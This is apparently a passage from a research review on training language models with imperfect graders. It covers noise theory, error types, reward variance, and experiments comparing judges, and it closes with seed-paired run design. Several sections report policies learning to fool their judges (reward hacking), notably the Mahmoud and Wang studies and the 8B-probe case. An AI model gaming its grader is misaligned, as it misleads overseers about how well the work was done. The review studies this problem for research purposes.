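The sign of J predicts the direction of learning well in Rad and colleagues' runs, which they repeated five times per setting. It predicts the size of the loss much less well across models. Lv's Llama policy had J = 0.4, where the theory predicts slow learning rather than collapse.

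Even the prediction for J = 0 has an exception. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi discuss, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a mathematics test after training on random rewards, compared with 29.1 points after training on correct ones. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Some researchers suspect that the Qwen model had seen the test problems before, and others that the optimizer strengthened habits the model already had. Either way, a gain on an old benchmark is weak evidence that the grader supplied useful information.

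### Whether noise changes the endpoint

Rad and colleagues argue that random noise changes the rate of learning but not its outcome. Their model follows the share p of wrong answers to a prompt. On average, the policy's updates change p at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, p falls until it reaches zero. A lower J slows the fall but doesn't stop it short, and with J = 0.5 training needs roughly twice as many steps. More compute could then make up for a worse grader.

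The paper's own runs are consistent with this but do not test it. After 1,410 updates, the policy had gained 8.0 points with the exact grader and 5.8 points at J = 0.7, and the paper draws no conclusion about where the curves would have ended.

Mitsuhashi and colleagues tested the prediction and concluded that the gap persists. Each doubling of the number of answers per prompt added about 3.4 points to the larger model's accuracy regardless of noise, so noisy runs improved but did not catch up with clean runs of the same group size. This conflicts with the theory less than it appears to, because the experiment varied the answers per prompt and stopped every run after one pass through the data, while the theory is about many more updates. The runs also included a KL penalty, a term that pulls the policy back toward the starting model. Rad and colleagues show that with such a penalty, the policy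 settles where this pull balances the push from the reward. A lower J moves that point closer to the starting model, so their theory predicts a lasting gap.

In an additional set of runs, more compute did make up for grading errors. The 1.5B policy trained with 64 answers per prompt and 30% of all verdicts flipped beat the one trained with 4 answers per prompt and a perfect grader. However, it used 16 times as many answers, and each setting had only one seed.

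Gupta and Joshi explain El Mansouri's large losses in a similar way. Those runs had a fixed length and a KL penalty but no clipping, which usually limits how far one update can move the policy. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points. Gupta and Joshi also report a final score of 51.8 with the natural errors of a rule-based checker, compared with 54.5 when a second grader corrected the false negatives.

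Whether a grader slows learning or changes its endpoint matters less when choosing between two graders than it does in theory, because Δ compares policies at a fixed budget. A grader that only slows learning still trains a worse policy if training stops before the slower arm catches up.

### Which kind of error does more harm

Studies disagree on whether false positives or false negatives are worse. Rad and colleagues compared two graders with J = 0.3. A strict one rejected 70% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, and policies trained with it solved 16.0% of problems. A lenient one accepted 70% of wrong answers and rejected no correct ones, and policies trained with it solved 14.6%. Mitsuhashi and colleagues, however, concluded that false negatives degrade performance faster.

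Much of this disagreement may come from how good the policy is. A weak policy writes mostly wrong answers, which a lenient grader may accept, while a strong policy writes mostly correct answers, which a strict grader may reject. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this into a difference in the average update. The policy in Rad's experiment was right 12.8% of the time before training. At that accuracy, an exact calculation for groups of eight puts the average advantage of correct answers above that of wrong answers by 0.75 under the strict grader and 0.60 under the lenient one. At 87.2% accuracy the two numbers swap, and at 50% the graders are equal. Because the calculation treats all prompts as equally hard, it indicates the direction of the difference but not its size.

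The equations that Mitsuhashi and colleagues fitted to their results follow this pattern. Their 0.5B policy reached about 40% accuracy with a perfect grader and groups of eight. For this policy, the equation gives a loss of 6.1 points when the grader accepts 30% of wrong answers and 2.1 points when it rejects 30% of correct ones, so false positives were worse. Their 1.5B policy reached about 61%, and for it false negatives were slightly worse. The equation gives a gain over clean training of 8.5 points with the false positives and 7.8 points with the false negatives. It is hard to believe that either kind of noise helped this much. A smooth curve fitted to single runs, some of which collapse at high noise, can easily overestimate accuracy at other noise levels.

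An experiment's design can also prevent it from detecting a difference between the two kinds of grading error. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye varied the two error rates separately, with one random decision to flip all passes in a group and another to flip all failures. If only one flip happens, all rewards in the group become equal and the update vanishes, while if both happen, the update reverses. Swapping the two rates does not change the probabilities of these outcomes, so, as they note, their sweep cannot show which error is worse.

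These results all concern random errors. With real graders, it probably matters more whether the policy can learn to cause the error. A policy usually loses little by learning to avoid false negatives, but it can stop solving problems altogether if it learns to trigger false positives.

### Reward variance and beneficial errors

For graders that score on a scale, Razin and colleagues also prove a lower bound on training time. Let V be the variance of the grader's scores across the starting policy's answers to a prompt, averaged over prompts. The time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), however accurate the grader is. Dividing V by 1,000 makes the bound ten times larger.

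V depends on the policy as well as on the grader. A reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's answers and nearly identical scores to another's, so no single reward model is best for all policies. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on an imperfect reward model sometimes worked better than training on the true reward, because the imperfect model's scores varied more.

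The bound applies most directly to algorithms that do not divide by the group's standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, so multiplying all the scores in a group by the same factor leaves the advantages almost unchanged, and compressing the scores does no harm by itself. Razin and colleagues still argue from their experiments that the practical lessons extend to GRPO.

Some grading errors can speed up training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified policy that chooses among a fixed set of answers. In one example, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the mediocre answer is much more likely at the start, exact training on the true reward first concentrates the policy on it and then stalls, because a policy that nearly always gives the same answer receives almost no gradient. If the grader wrongly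 scores the mediocre answer at −1, the policy moves straight to the best answer. The paper proves that the time saved can be arbitrarily large when the best answer is rare enough at the start.

Other errors are harmless in their analysis. An answer the policy almost never produces has little influence whatever its score, and an answer scored below the policy's current average generally loses probability anyway, so its exact score matters little.

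The authors tested whether this helps to choose a reward model. They trained four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, three runs each, and used a separate reward model as a stand-in for true quality. For each policy, they correlated the reward models' ranking accuracy with the improvement from training. They also tried a modified accuracy that does not penalize a ranking error if the worse answers all score below the policy's average. The modified measure usually predicted improvement better, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. PRIME reported a much stronger relationship, with an R² of over 0.9, but for mathematics and engineering rather than general instructions.

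The theory matters in practice for rubrics and test suites, which often give partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once, where a constraint might be to start the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier for the starting model, a reward of 0.5 per constraint could lead the policy to learn only the easy one. A reward given only for satisfying both constraints could teach it both.

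### Sharing noise within a group

Two graders with the same error rate can produce different updates if their errors are correlated differently within a group. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye compared several patterns of noise, all with an error rate of 10% and a J of 0.8. The reward was the share of three unit tests that a program passed. Training without noise gave a final score of 0.884. Flipping all the verdicts in randomly chosen groups gave 0.883, flipping all the verdicts on randomly chosen programs gave 0.863, and flipping individual test results gave 0.852.

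Flipping a whole group reverses every advantage in it, so the answers in a group are ordered either entirely correctly, which happens nine times out of ten, or entirely backwards. Independent flips scramble the order inside many more groups. The evidence that the two kinds of flips lead to different outcomes is thin, because the experiments with noise on programs and on individual tests used only two seeds each.

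Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, examined the same issue from the gradient to the trained policy. Consider a group of G correct answers and a grader that rejects each correct answer with probability q, independently of the others. A perfect grader would give no update. The noisy grader creates a false contrast unless it accepts all the answers or rejects them all, which happens with probability

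P(false contrast) = 1 − (1 − q)^G − q^G

If the grader independently rejects each correct answer with probability q, the chance that it rejects at least one in a group of eight correct answers is 15% at q = 0.02, 34% at q = 0.05 and 57% at q = 0.10. When it rejects exactly one, that answer gets an advantage of −2.47 in Sakib's implementation and the other seven get +0.35. If the grader instead makes one random decision for the whole group, the rewards stay equal and the update stays zero. Each answer still has probability q of being rejected, so the grader's accuracy does not change.

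Sharing does not always make the update less noisy, because it sometimes wipes out a useful group entirely. For updates that subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, Sakib derives the exact difference in variance, summed over all trained weights:

Var(shared) − Var(independent) = q(1 − q) × [E‖g‖² − (1/G²) E Σ r*ᵢ‖Sᵢ − S̄‖²]

Here g is the group's update under a perfect grader, Sᵢ is the direction of weight change that makes answer i more probable, and S̄ is the mean of these directions. Sharing helps when the directions for the correct answers differ enough. In a toy problem with two actions, they don't differ enough, and sharing more than doubled the variance of the update even though it made the reward comparisons less noisy.

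The main experiment trained Qwen3.5-2B to handle customer requests in a simulated back office with thirteen tools. Each run had 100 steps with 24 prompts and eight attempts per prompt. With q = 0.10, independent noise created a false contrast in 2,080 of 3,726 all-correct groups, or 55.8%, close to the predicted 57.0%. Shared noise created no false contrasts in 3,989 all-correct groups.

Sakib also measured the variance of the updates at eight saved checkpoints. Sharing lowered it by 21 to 30%. The reduction was limited because grader noise caused only 29 to 37% of the variance. The rest came from differences between tasks and from the policy's own sampling, which sharing does not affect.

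The learning curves barely differed. The planned measure was the average true success rate over the course of training, with evaluations on 64 tasks every 20 steps:

| Seed | Shared noise | Independent noise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.891 | 0.890 | +0.001 |
| 1 | 0.852 | 0.832 | +0.020 |
| 2 | 0.850 | 0.863 | −0.013 |
| Mean | 0.864 | 0.862 | +0.003 |

The 95% interval for the mean difference runs from −0.029 to +0.033. Sakib had preregistered success as a mean difference of at least 0.03, with all three seeds positive. The result did not meet this criterion, but the interval includes a benefit of 0.03, so the effect is unresolved.

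The criterion of a 0.03 gain was probably out of reach. Two reference runs with a perfect grader averaged 0.878, only 0.016 above the independent-noise runs, so rearranging the noise was unlikely to gain 0.03 when removing all of it gained about half that. Other sources of variation were also larger than the effect. When Sakib repeated the seed-1 run with shared noise on a different type of accelerator, the success measure was 0.902 instead of 0.852.

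The variance measurement used checkpoints from a companion experiment, not the runs in the table, so the 21 to 30% may not hold exactly for those runs. In the companion experiment, the noise came from failing tools, and all attempts at a prompt shared the same failures. Sharing failures reduced the variance of the updates by 40 to 63%, and the learning measure rose by 0.037 on average (interval −0.004 to +0.078). For seed 1, however, the policy trained with shared failures did no better than its counterpart (a difference of −0.002), even though sharing reduced the variance by 48 to 63% at the later checkpoints.

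## What happened when policies were trained with graders of different quality

The most direct evidence on whether a more accurate grader trains a better policy comes from experiments that train the same starting model several times and change only the grader. Most of these experiments use rubrics, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Most also train only once with each grader.

### Twelve graders selected from 52

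Plesner and colleagues compared the most graders. They first had 52 models grade Qwen3 8B's answers to hard questions from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with rubrics. The models' agreement with Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 51% to 96%. They chose 12 of the models as training graders, including the one with the lowest agreement.

Each of the 12 graders then supplied the rewards for a GRPO run of about 100 steps with Qwen3 8B as the policy, and most were also used to train smaller Qwen3 models. Three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) scored the trained policies on 140 other HealthBench tasks, and the table gives the average of their scores. F1 measures each grader's agreement with the same three models on a separate set of 40 tasks.

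| Training grader | F1 | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 120B | 0.79 | 0.43 | – | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 flash preview | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.46 | – | – |
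| Ministral 14B | 0.70 | 0.41 | – | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Mistral 4 small | 0.60 | 0.38 | – | 0.28 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

LFM2 24B's low agreement correctly indicated that it was a bad choice of grader. The 1.7B policy trained with it cut its answers from about 800 tokens to about one. But agreement did not predict the problem with Qwen3 8B, which had the same F1 as Gemma 4 26B and ruined all three policies trained with it. Those policies came from separate runs with different starting models, so bad luck in a single run is an unlikely explanation. The training logs do not establish what went wrong.

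Among the remaining graders, F1 is a poor guide to the ranking. The earlier reversal between GPT oss 20B and Grok 4.20 calls for some caution, because Grok's agreement figures are identical for the hard tasks and for the mixed set in the table, which suggests that both come from a single measurement. On the hard tasks alone, the reversal is smaller. GPT oss 20B has an F1 of 0.78 and a policy score of 0.28, while Grok has an F1 of 0.71 and a policy score of 0.32.

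The comparison between GPT oss 20B and Gemma 4 26B has somewhat better support. GPT oss 20B had the higher F1, but the policy trained with it scored lower at all three sizes, by eight, three and six points. But anyone can find such a pair by searching a table of 12 graders, so this is still weak evidence about these two in particular.

On PRBench, which covers financial and legal questions, the choice of grader mattered less. Five graders with F1 between 0.66 and 0.77 all produced policies that scored 0.45 on the finance tasks, up from 0.23 before training. GPT oss 120B had an F1 of 0.76, but the policy trained with it scored only 0.38. During that run, the share of answers cut off at the 5,000-token limit rose from 9% to 96%. The low score may therefore be due more to how the length limit interacted with this grader than to the accuracy of its verdicts.

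None of these scores has an interval showing how much it varies between training runs, so Plesner and colleagues describe them as observed outcomes and do not treat small gaps between them as significant.

### When rewards barely differ within a group

F1 also doesn't measure how far apart a grader's scores for competing answers are. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found an apparent case of this problem when they tested small Qwen3 models as graders. They used the models as generative judges, which write out a verdict on each criterion, and also with probes. A probe is a simple classifier, trained on GPT-4o's verdicts, that uses the model's internal activations to estimate the probability that a criterion is met.

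Five judges each graded one training run of Qwen3-4B-Base, with the same seed, data and settings. GPT-4o then scored the resulting policies on 100 held-out science questions. Agreement in the table is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met".

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o | Policy score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490 to 0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573 to 0.708 |
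| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514 to 0.659 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432 to 0.575 |
| 8B generative judge | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.523 to 0.662 |
| No training | – | 0.232 | 0.170 to 0.301 |

The most accurate judge trained the worst of the five policies. To find out why, Xie and colleagues looked at eight rollout groups of four answers, saved at the end of each run. The 8B probe gave every answer a reward close to 1, and its rewards had an average standard deviation within a group of 0.0005, compared with 0.032 for the 1.7B probe and 0.102 for the generative judge.

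Near-constant rewards are a plausible cause, but the evidence for this is weak. GRPO rescales the rewards in each group, so small differences do harm only if they are mostly noise, and the diagnostic did not test whether they were. The groups also come from the end of training, so the saturation could be an effect rather than a cause. A policy that had learned to fool the probe would also get near-perfect rewards, and one answer from this policy was full of stray formatting markers and got a score of zero from GPT-4o.

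The 1.7B probe that supplied the rewards was fitted separately, on 500 labeled answers, so the agreement figure in the table is for a closely related probe rather than this one. GPT-4o also both labeled the probes' training data and scored the final policies, which could favor the probes over the generative judge.

The intervals come from resampling the 100 questions. The intervals for the 1.7B and 8B probes barely overlap, so the two policies probably differ in quality on questions of this kind. But with only one seed per judge, the experiment can't show that the judges caused the difference.

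Keeping the same judge model and changing how it gives its verdicts is a cleaner way to study reward differences. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with two judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (this is not the Zhang who compared test suites). They trained two policies, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, on medical and on scientific questions, and GPT-OSS-120B scored each policy on two tests in its field. They report means and standard deviations over repeated runs, but not the number of runs.

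In one experiment, the judge rated each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of answering true or false. Ratings produced fewer tied rewards in all eight settings, and the policies trained with them scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons. This is weak evidence, because a fair coin gives at least 10 heads in 16 tosses 23% of the time. The comparisons are also not independent, because each policy was scored on two tests.

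With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, policies trained on ratings beat those trained on true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight comparisons, although the ratings had lower measured accuracy in all four settings. These results don't establish that a less accurate grader trained a better policy, because the two accuracies use different scales. A verdict is scored as either right or wrong, while a rating loses credit in proportion to its distance from the average rating of three reference models.

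Zhang and colleagues also recorded how many groups had identical rewards, over the first 80 steps of one seed. The results suggest that losing such groups need not cost much:

- When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct judged all criteria in one call instead of one at a time, uniform groups rose from 2.6% to 33.8% for Qwen3-1.7B on science. The policy's score on the matching test fell from 0.516 to 0.494, with a standard deviation of 0.005 in both arms.
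- When GPT-OSS-20B gave verdicts without a written critique, uniform groups rose from 6.2% to 38.8% for the same policy on medicine. Its scores on the two medical tests hardly moved (0.321 to 0.323 and 0.261 to 0.262).

Wasted groups increased by a similar amount in both cases, but only one showed a visible loss. In that case the judge had also become more lenient, so its errors may have caused the loss, rather than the missing updates.

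### Weak and strong graders

The effect of grader quality on the policy is easier to see when the graders differ widely. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of a reference panel of three frontier models on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with it on 92.1% of the criteria in each subject. The four main runs, one for each combination of grader and subject, shared all other settings.

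With the weak grader, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score leveled off. To track this, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training grader had newly credited since the previous checkpoint and computed the importance-weighted share that all three panel members rejected. In the medical run with the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65%. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

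On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong grader was still improving at its last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. The gap between the two policies therefore depends on when training stops and on whether the comparison uses final or best checkpoints.

The intervals in this study account only for variation across test prompts. 14B and 32B policies trained with the weak grader on medical questions showed the same rise in rejected credits, which loosely repeats part of the result. The comparison with the strong grader still relies on one run per subject.

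Whether training appeared to help at all also depended on the evaluation method. The panel preferred the policy trained with the strong medical grader over the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without one. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but longer and less accurate. The strong grader still produced a better policy than the weak one under both methods. Without a rubric, overall quality fell by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale with the strong grader and by 2.26 with the weak one.

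### Policies scored against an answer key

Checking a policy's answers against an answer key avoids this dependence on a model's opinion. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained Qwen2.5 policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics. The training graders were eight language models that were given the problem and the policy's solution but no answer key. Wang then checked the policies' answers to 200 held-out problems against the key. The study covers 12 combinations of grader and policy, with two to four seeds each.

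Wang measured each judge's quality by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The answers came from the policies themselves before the reinforcement learning began. For the 0.5B policy, which started at an accuracy of 0.33, the results after 150 steps were:

| Training grader | AUC | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 0.25 |
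| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 0.30 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 0.11 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 0.09 |
| Answer key | – | 0.32 |

Here the more accurate grader nearly always trained the better policy. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.93, and the two rankings match exactly for the five graders that trained the 1.5B policy. But accuracy mainly determined how much the grader harmed the policy, and no combination's average ever rose by more than four points during training.

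Wang tested whether the training recipe could work by using the answer key as the reward, with two seeds per policy. The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems (interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its failure to improve under the judges can be attributed to the judges. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), so it is unclear whether any grader could have improved it in 150 steps.

The measured gain also depends on how the policy generates its test answers. The accuracies above come from greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most probable next token. After 50 steps with the Qwen2.5-3B judge, the 1.5B policy had gained 23 points when its answers were randomly sampled, but only 3.5 points under greedy decoding, with an interval that includes zero. Training had mostly made the policy give its most likely answer more consistently, which would have looked like a large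 improvement from the judge if the evaluation had used only random sampling.

Wang mainly examined how thoroughly the policies learned to fool their judges, measured as the rise in a judge's false positive rate divided by the largest possible rise. Judges with a higher AUC tended to be fooled less, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across the 12 combinations (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Wang notes that this interval is too narrow because it treats the combinations as independent, although they share judges and policies.

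A single run can mislead because results vary between seeds. In four runs, the 1.5B policy was trained with the Qwen2.5-7B judge. The measure of fooling reached one half at step 51 in one run and at steps 88 and 90 in two others. In the fourth, it was still below one half at step 150.

### A better-calibrated reward

A grader can also improve without changing which answers it ranks highest. A reward is calibrated when its scores match the probability that an answer is correct, so that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right. In one experiment, the calibration error, which is the typical gap between the score and the true frequency, fell from 0.141 to 0.074. The policy trained with the better-calibrated reward scored 1.30 points higher than the comparison policy, with an interval from −0.50 to +3.10.

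The evidence that the grader improved looks strong here, since its error fell by almost half. The evidence that it trained a better policy is inconclusive, because the interval includes both no effect and a gain of three points. The researchers also built the reward they were testing, so a replication by another group would be more useful than usual.

The interval is also too narrow for the claim about outcomes. It includes uncertainty from the choice of test problems but not from the training seeds, because there was only one training run per reward.

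A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the interval is a 95% interval, its standard error is about 0.92 points. Suppose that the true score of a run varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, independently in the two arms. The variance of the difference then grows by 1² + 1² = 2, so

standard error = √(0.92² + 2) = 1.69

and the interval widens to about −2.0 to +4.6. The one-point figure is invented, and a single run per arm gives no way to estimate the real one.

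The experiment could also show only a limited benefit from a better grader, because in 57% of the rollout groups the answers were all correct or all wrong. Ranking correct answers above wrong ones more reliably could help only in the other 43%. A calibrated reward can still give slightly different scores when a group's answers are all correct or all wrong, but those differences push the policy toward something other than correctness.

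### What a correlation across graders can show

The studies differ in how well they can separate a grader's effect from the luck of a run:

| Study | Training graders | Runs per grader and policy | What the uncertainty figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | 12 models | 1 | None given for policy scores |
| Xie and colleagues | 5 judges | 1 | Test questions |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2 models, several ways of giving verdicts | Repeated, number not given | Variation between runs |
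| Mahmoud and colleagues | 2 models | 1 | Test prompts |
| Wang | 8 models | 2 to 4 | Seeds for the depth of fooling, judge–policy combinations for correlations |

The correlation between accuracy and policy score across many graders may not reliably measure the effect of accuracy, because one or two graders can change it substantially. Plesner and colleagues tested 12 graders. For the 8B policies in the HealthBench table, the correlation between F1 and policy score is 0.15. It rises to 0.58 without Qwen3 8B, whose policy collapsed, and falls to 0.28 when LFM2 24B, the grader with the lowest F1, is also left out. Because the 0.58 correlation is based on only 11 graders, its 95% interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.88.

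Plesner and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a larger regression covering all their domains. When they excluded Qwen3 8B as a grader, accuracy accounted for about 65% of the variation linked to the choice of grader. When they included it as a grader and looked only at 8B policies, no measure of agreement accounted for more than about 10%.

As with PRIME, the range of graders explains much of the difference between this study and Wang's. Wang's judges ranged from barely usable to fairly good, and training with a bad one could lower a policy's accuracy from 33% to 2%. Wang also measured AUC on the policies' own answers, against exact labels, and averaged over seeds. A strong correlation under these conditions is good evidence that avoiding bad graders helps, but much weaker evidence that the better of two similar graders will train a better policy. In Wang's table, the judge with an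 AUC of 0.842 trained a better policy than the judge with an AUC of 0.844.

Even a strong correlation would not show that accuracy itself made the difference, because graders differ in other ways that affect training. Two graders with the same F1 can differ in how lenient they are, how widely they spread their scores, whether they favor long answers and how easily a policy can fool them. In Wang's experiment, for example, judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three model families ended up being fooled at rates of 37%, 67% and 85%. Wang also limits the finding about AUC to untrained judges, since other researchers have found that fine-tuning can make a math grader more accurate but still easy to exploit.

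Each grader had only one training run, so chance affects every point on the plot. Leaving out Qwen3 8B and LFM2 24B, the other ten graders in the HealthBench table produced 8B policies that scored between 0.37 and 0.46. If all ten graders were equally good and repeated runs varied with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best and worst of ten runs would differ by about 0.09 on average, which matches the observed gap.

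A three-point spread may be too large to come from variation between runs alone. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the standard deviation between runs on HealthBench was between 0.3 and 1.4 points, which would produce a spread of roughly one to four points among policies trained with ten equally good graders. On that basis, some of the differences are probably real. But those figures come from smaller policies and a different evaluation, and one arm of the experiments had a standard deviation of 7.1 points on another test.

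Luck also inflates the results of whichever grader looks best. Plesner and colleagues highlight Gemma 4 26B as a cheap grader whose policies scored only one point below the best available ones on average, but they chose it after seeing the scores. Lucky runs made a grader more likely to be chosen, so its policies could well do worse in a repeat. They launched some configurations more than once, but these were not controlled repetitions with new seeds, and in one case the software that ran the grader had also changed.

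## Pairing training runs by random seed

Scores vary by chance from one training run to the next, so a comparison of two graders needs several seeds. Using the same seeds for both graders may cancel some of this variation, because subtracting one policy's score from the other's removes any effect the seed has equally on both.

### How to run a pair

1. Fix the list of seeds before training starts.
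2. For each seed, start both runs from the same weights. If the policy trains through an adapter, the adapter's random initial values must match too.
3. Give both runs the same prompts in the same order, and the same seeds for sampling answers.
4. Keep the learning rate, number of updates, length limit, batch sizes, software and type of accelerator the same. A team with two types of accelerator can use both, as long as the two runs of each pair share one type. Sakib arranged the runs this way.
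5. Change the grader and nothing else.
6. Score both final policies on the same problems with the same evaluation grader and sampling seeds, then subtract the old-grader score from the new-grader score.

Zhang's comparison of two test suites followed this plan closely, with 400 steps on the same 250 tasks in both arms.

The setup is worth checking before the full runs. Before several of their studies, Singh and colleagues ran short trials to confirm that paired configurations differed only in the intended setting and shared their first iteration. When the graders differ, the rewards may differ from the start, but the first batch of answers should still be identical because no reward has affected the weights yet.

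Using the same settings for both arms can still favor one of them. Singh and colleagues found that doubling the learning rate raised ordinary GRPO's score by 1.9 points on one model and lowered it by 3.2 on another. If a team tuned its learning rate with the old grader, a paired comparison measures the effect of switching to the new grader without retuning. The new grader may do better with its own tuning.

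### What pairing does to the variance

Let Y₁ and Y₀ be the scores of the new-grader and old-grader runs with the same seed, σ₁ and σ₀ their standard deviations across seeds, and ρ the seed correlation. For one pair,

Var(Y₁ − Y₀) = Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀) = σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀

Pairs with different seeds are independent of one another, so averaging n differences divides this by n:

Var(mean paired difference) = (σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀) / n

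If every run had its own seed, the covariance would be zero and the variance would be (σ₁² + σ₀²)/n. Both designs give an unbiased estimate of Δ, so pairing affects only the precision. When the two standard deviations are equal, pairing multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ. A seed correlation of 0.75 therefore halves the standard error, which would otherwise take four times as many runs. A correlation of zero leaves the variance unchanged, and a negative correlation increases it.

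Pairing helps less when one arm varies much more than the other. If one arm's scores have three times the standard deviation of the other's, even a perfect correlation removes only 60% of the variance of the difference between them. Such unequal spread could easily occur if policies sometimes collapse under one of the graders.

The idea comes from simulation research, where it is called common random numbers. An engineer comparing two layouts for a bank can send the same simulated customers through both, so that a busy morning affects both layouts. Sakib credits the technique to Kahn and Marshall (1953), and cites Glasserman and Yao (1992) for the point that its benefit depends on the covariance it creates. Sakib's own experiment used common random numbers at a different level, sharing noise among the answers to one prompt within a single run.

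### An economic simulation where pairing helped

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested the method on whole training runs. The simulation had 100 households and a government that learned to set taxes. In one arm, the government could also learn to pay a universal basic income. Sharma trained the government to raise GDP, reduce inequality, or do both, using the same 22 seeds in both arms, for 44 runs per objective.

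The seed correlations were high across the three objectives, ranging from 0.92 to 0.99 for GDP and from 0.68 to 0.96 for wealth inequality. The table shows the estimated effects of adding the basic income when the government pursued both goals. Inequality is measured by the Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone has the same amount.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% interval, paired | 95% interval, unpaired |
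|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth inequality | −0.039 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |
| Income inequality | −0.022 | −0.044 to −0.000 | −0.077 to 0.033 |
| Taxes as a share of GDP | 0.045 | 0.008 to 0.081 | −0.058 to 0.147 |
| GDP per head (units of 10⁵) | −0.94 | −3.14 to 1.26 | −23.05 to 21.17 |

The estimates are the same in both analyses because they average the same runs. For inequality and taxes, the interval excludes zero only with pairing, although for income inequality the margin is smaller than the rounding error. The GDP interval includes zero either way but is ten times narrower with pairing. By Sharma's formula, 44 paired runs with a seed correlation of 0.963 are as precise as about 1,200 independent ones.

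Sharma tentatively suggests that each seed leads the government toward one of a few distinct tax regimes, and that adding a basic income only adjusts the policy within that regime. The GDP results support this, since the two policies trained with the same seed usually differed by less than 15% of the variation between seeds. For wealth inequality, the figure was 50 to 70%, so the seed mattered less.

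Correlations are likely to be lower when training language models with different graders. Sharma's regimes depended on the random starting point of learning, but language-model runs usually start from the same pretrained weights whatever the seed. The seed then mainly controls the order of the prompts and the sampling of answers, and the sampled answers soon differ even between runs that share a seed. A different grader also rewards different behavior, so it may change the kind of policy a run produces. If a policy learns to fool one grader but not the other, sharing a seed will not keep the two runs alike.

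### How two paired runs come apart

Two paired runs start with the same weights, prompts and random numbers, so they should generate the same first batch of answers. If the two graders then produce the same advantages, the updates are identical and the runs stay identical. But the runs usually diverge early. For example, if the graders give different grades to 2% of answers, independently, and each update uses 64 answers, the chance of at least one difference in the first batch is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or 73%.

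The first differing update leaves the two policies with slightly different token probabilities. The same random number still usually selects the same token, but once one token changes, the rest of the answer can change too. If one token in a thousand changed this way, about a third of all 400-token answers would differ. Those answers would receive different rewards, which would push the weights further apart at the next update.

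The order of the prompts can stay the same throughout training. In one of Singh and colleagues' studies, two arms that drew candidate prompts from a shared stream saw identical candidates in all 14,885 iterations they had in common, long after their policies had diverged. With some training recipes, however, the prompts diverge too. Dynamic sampling, for example, discards groups in which every answer gets the same reward and draws more prompts until the batch is full. Two graders will discard different groups, so the arms will work through the prompts at different speeds.

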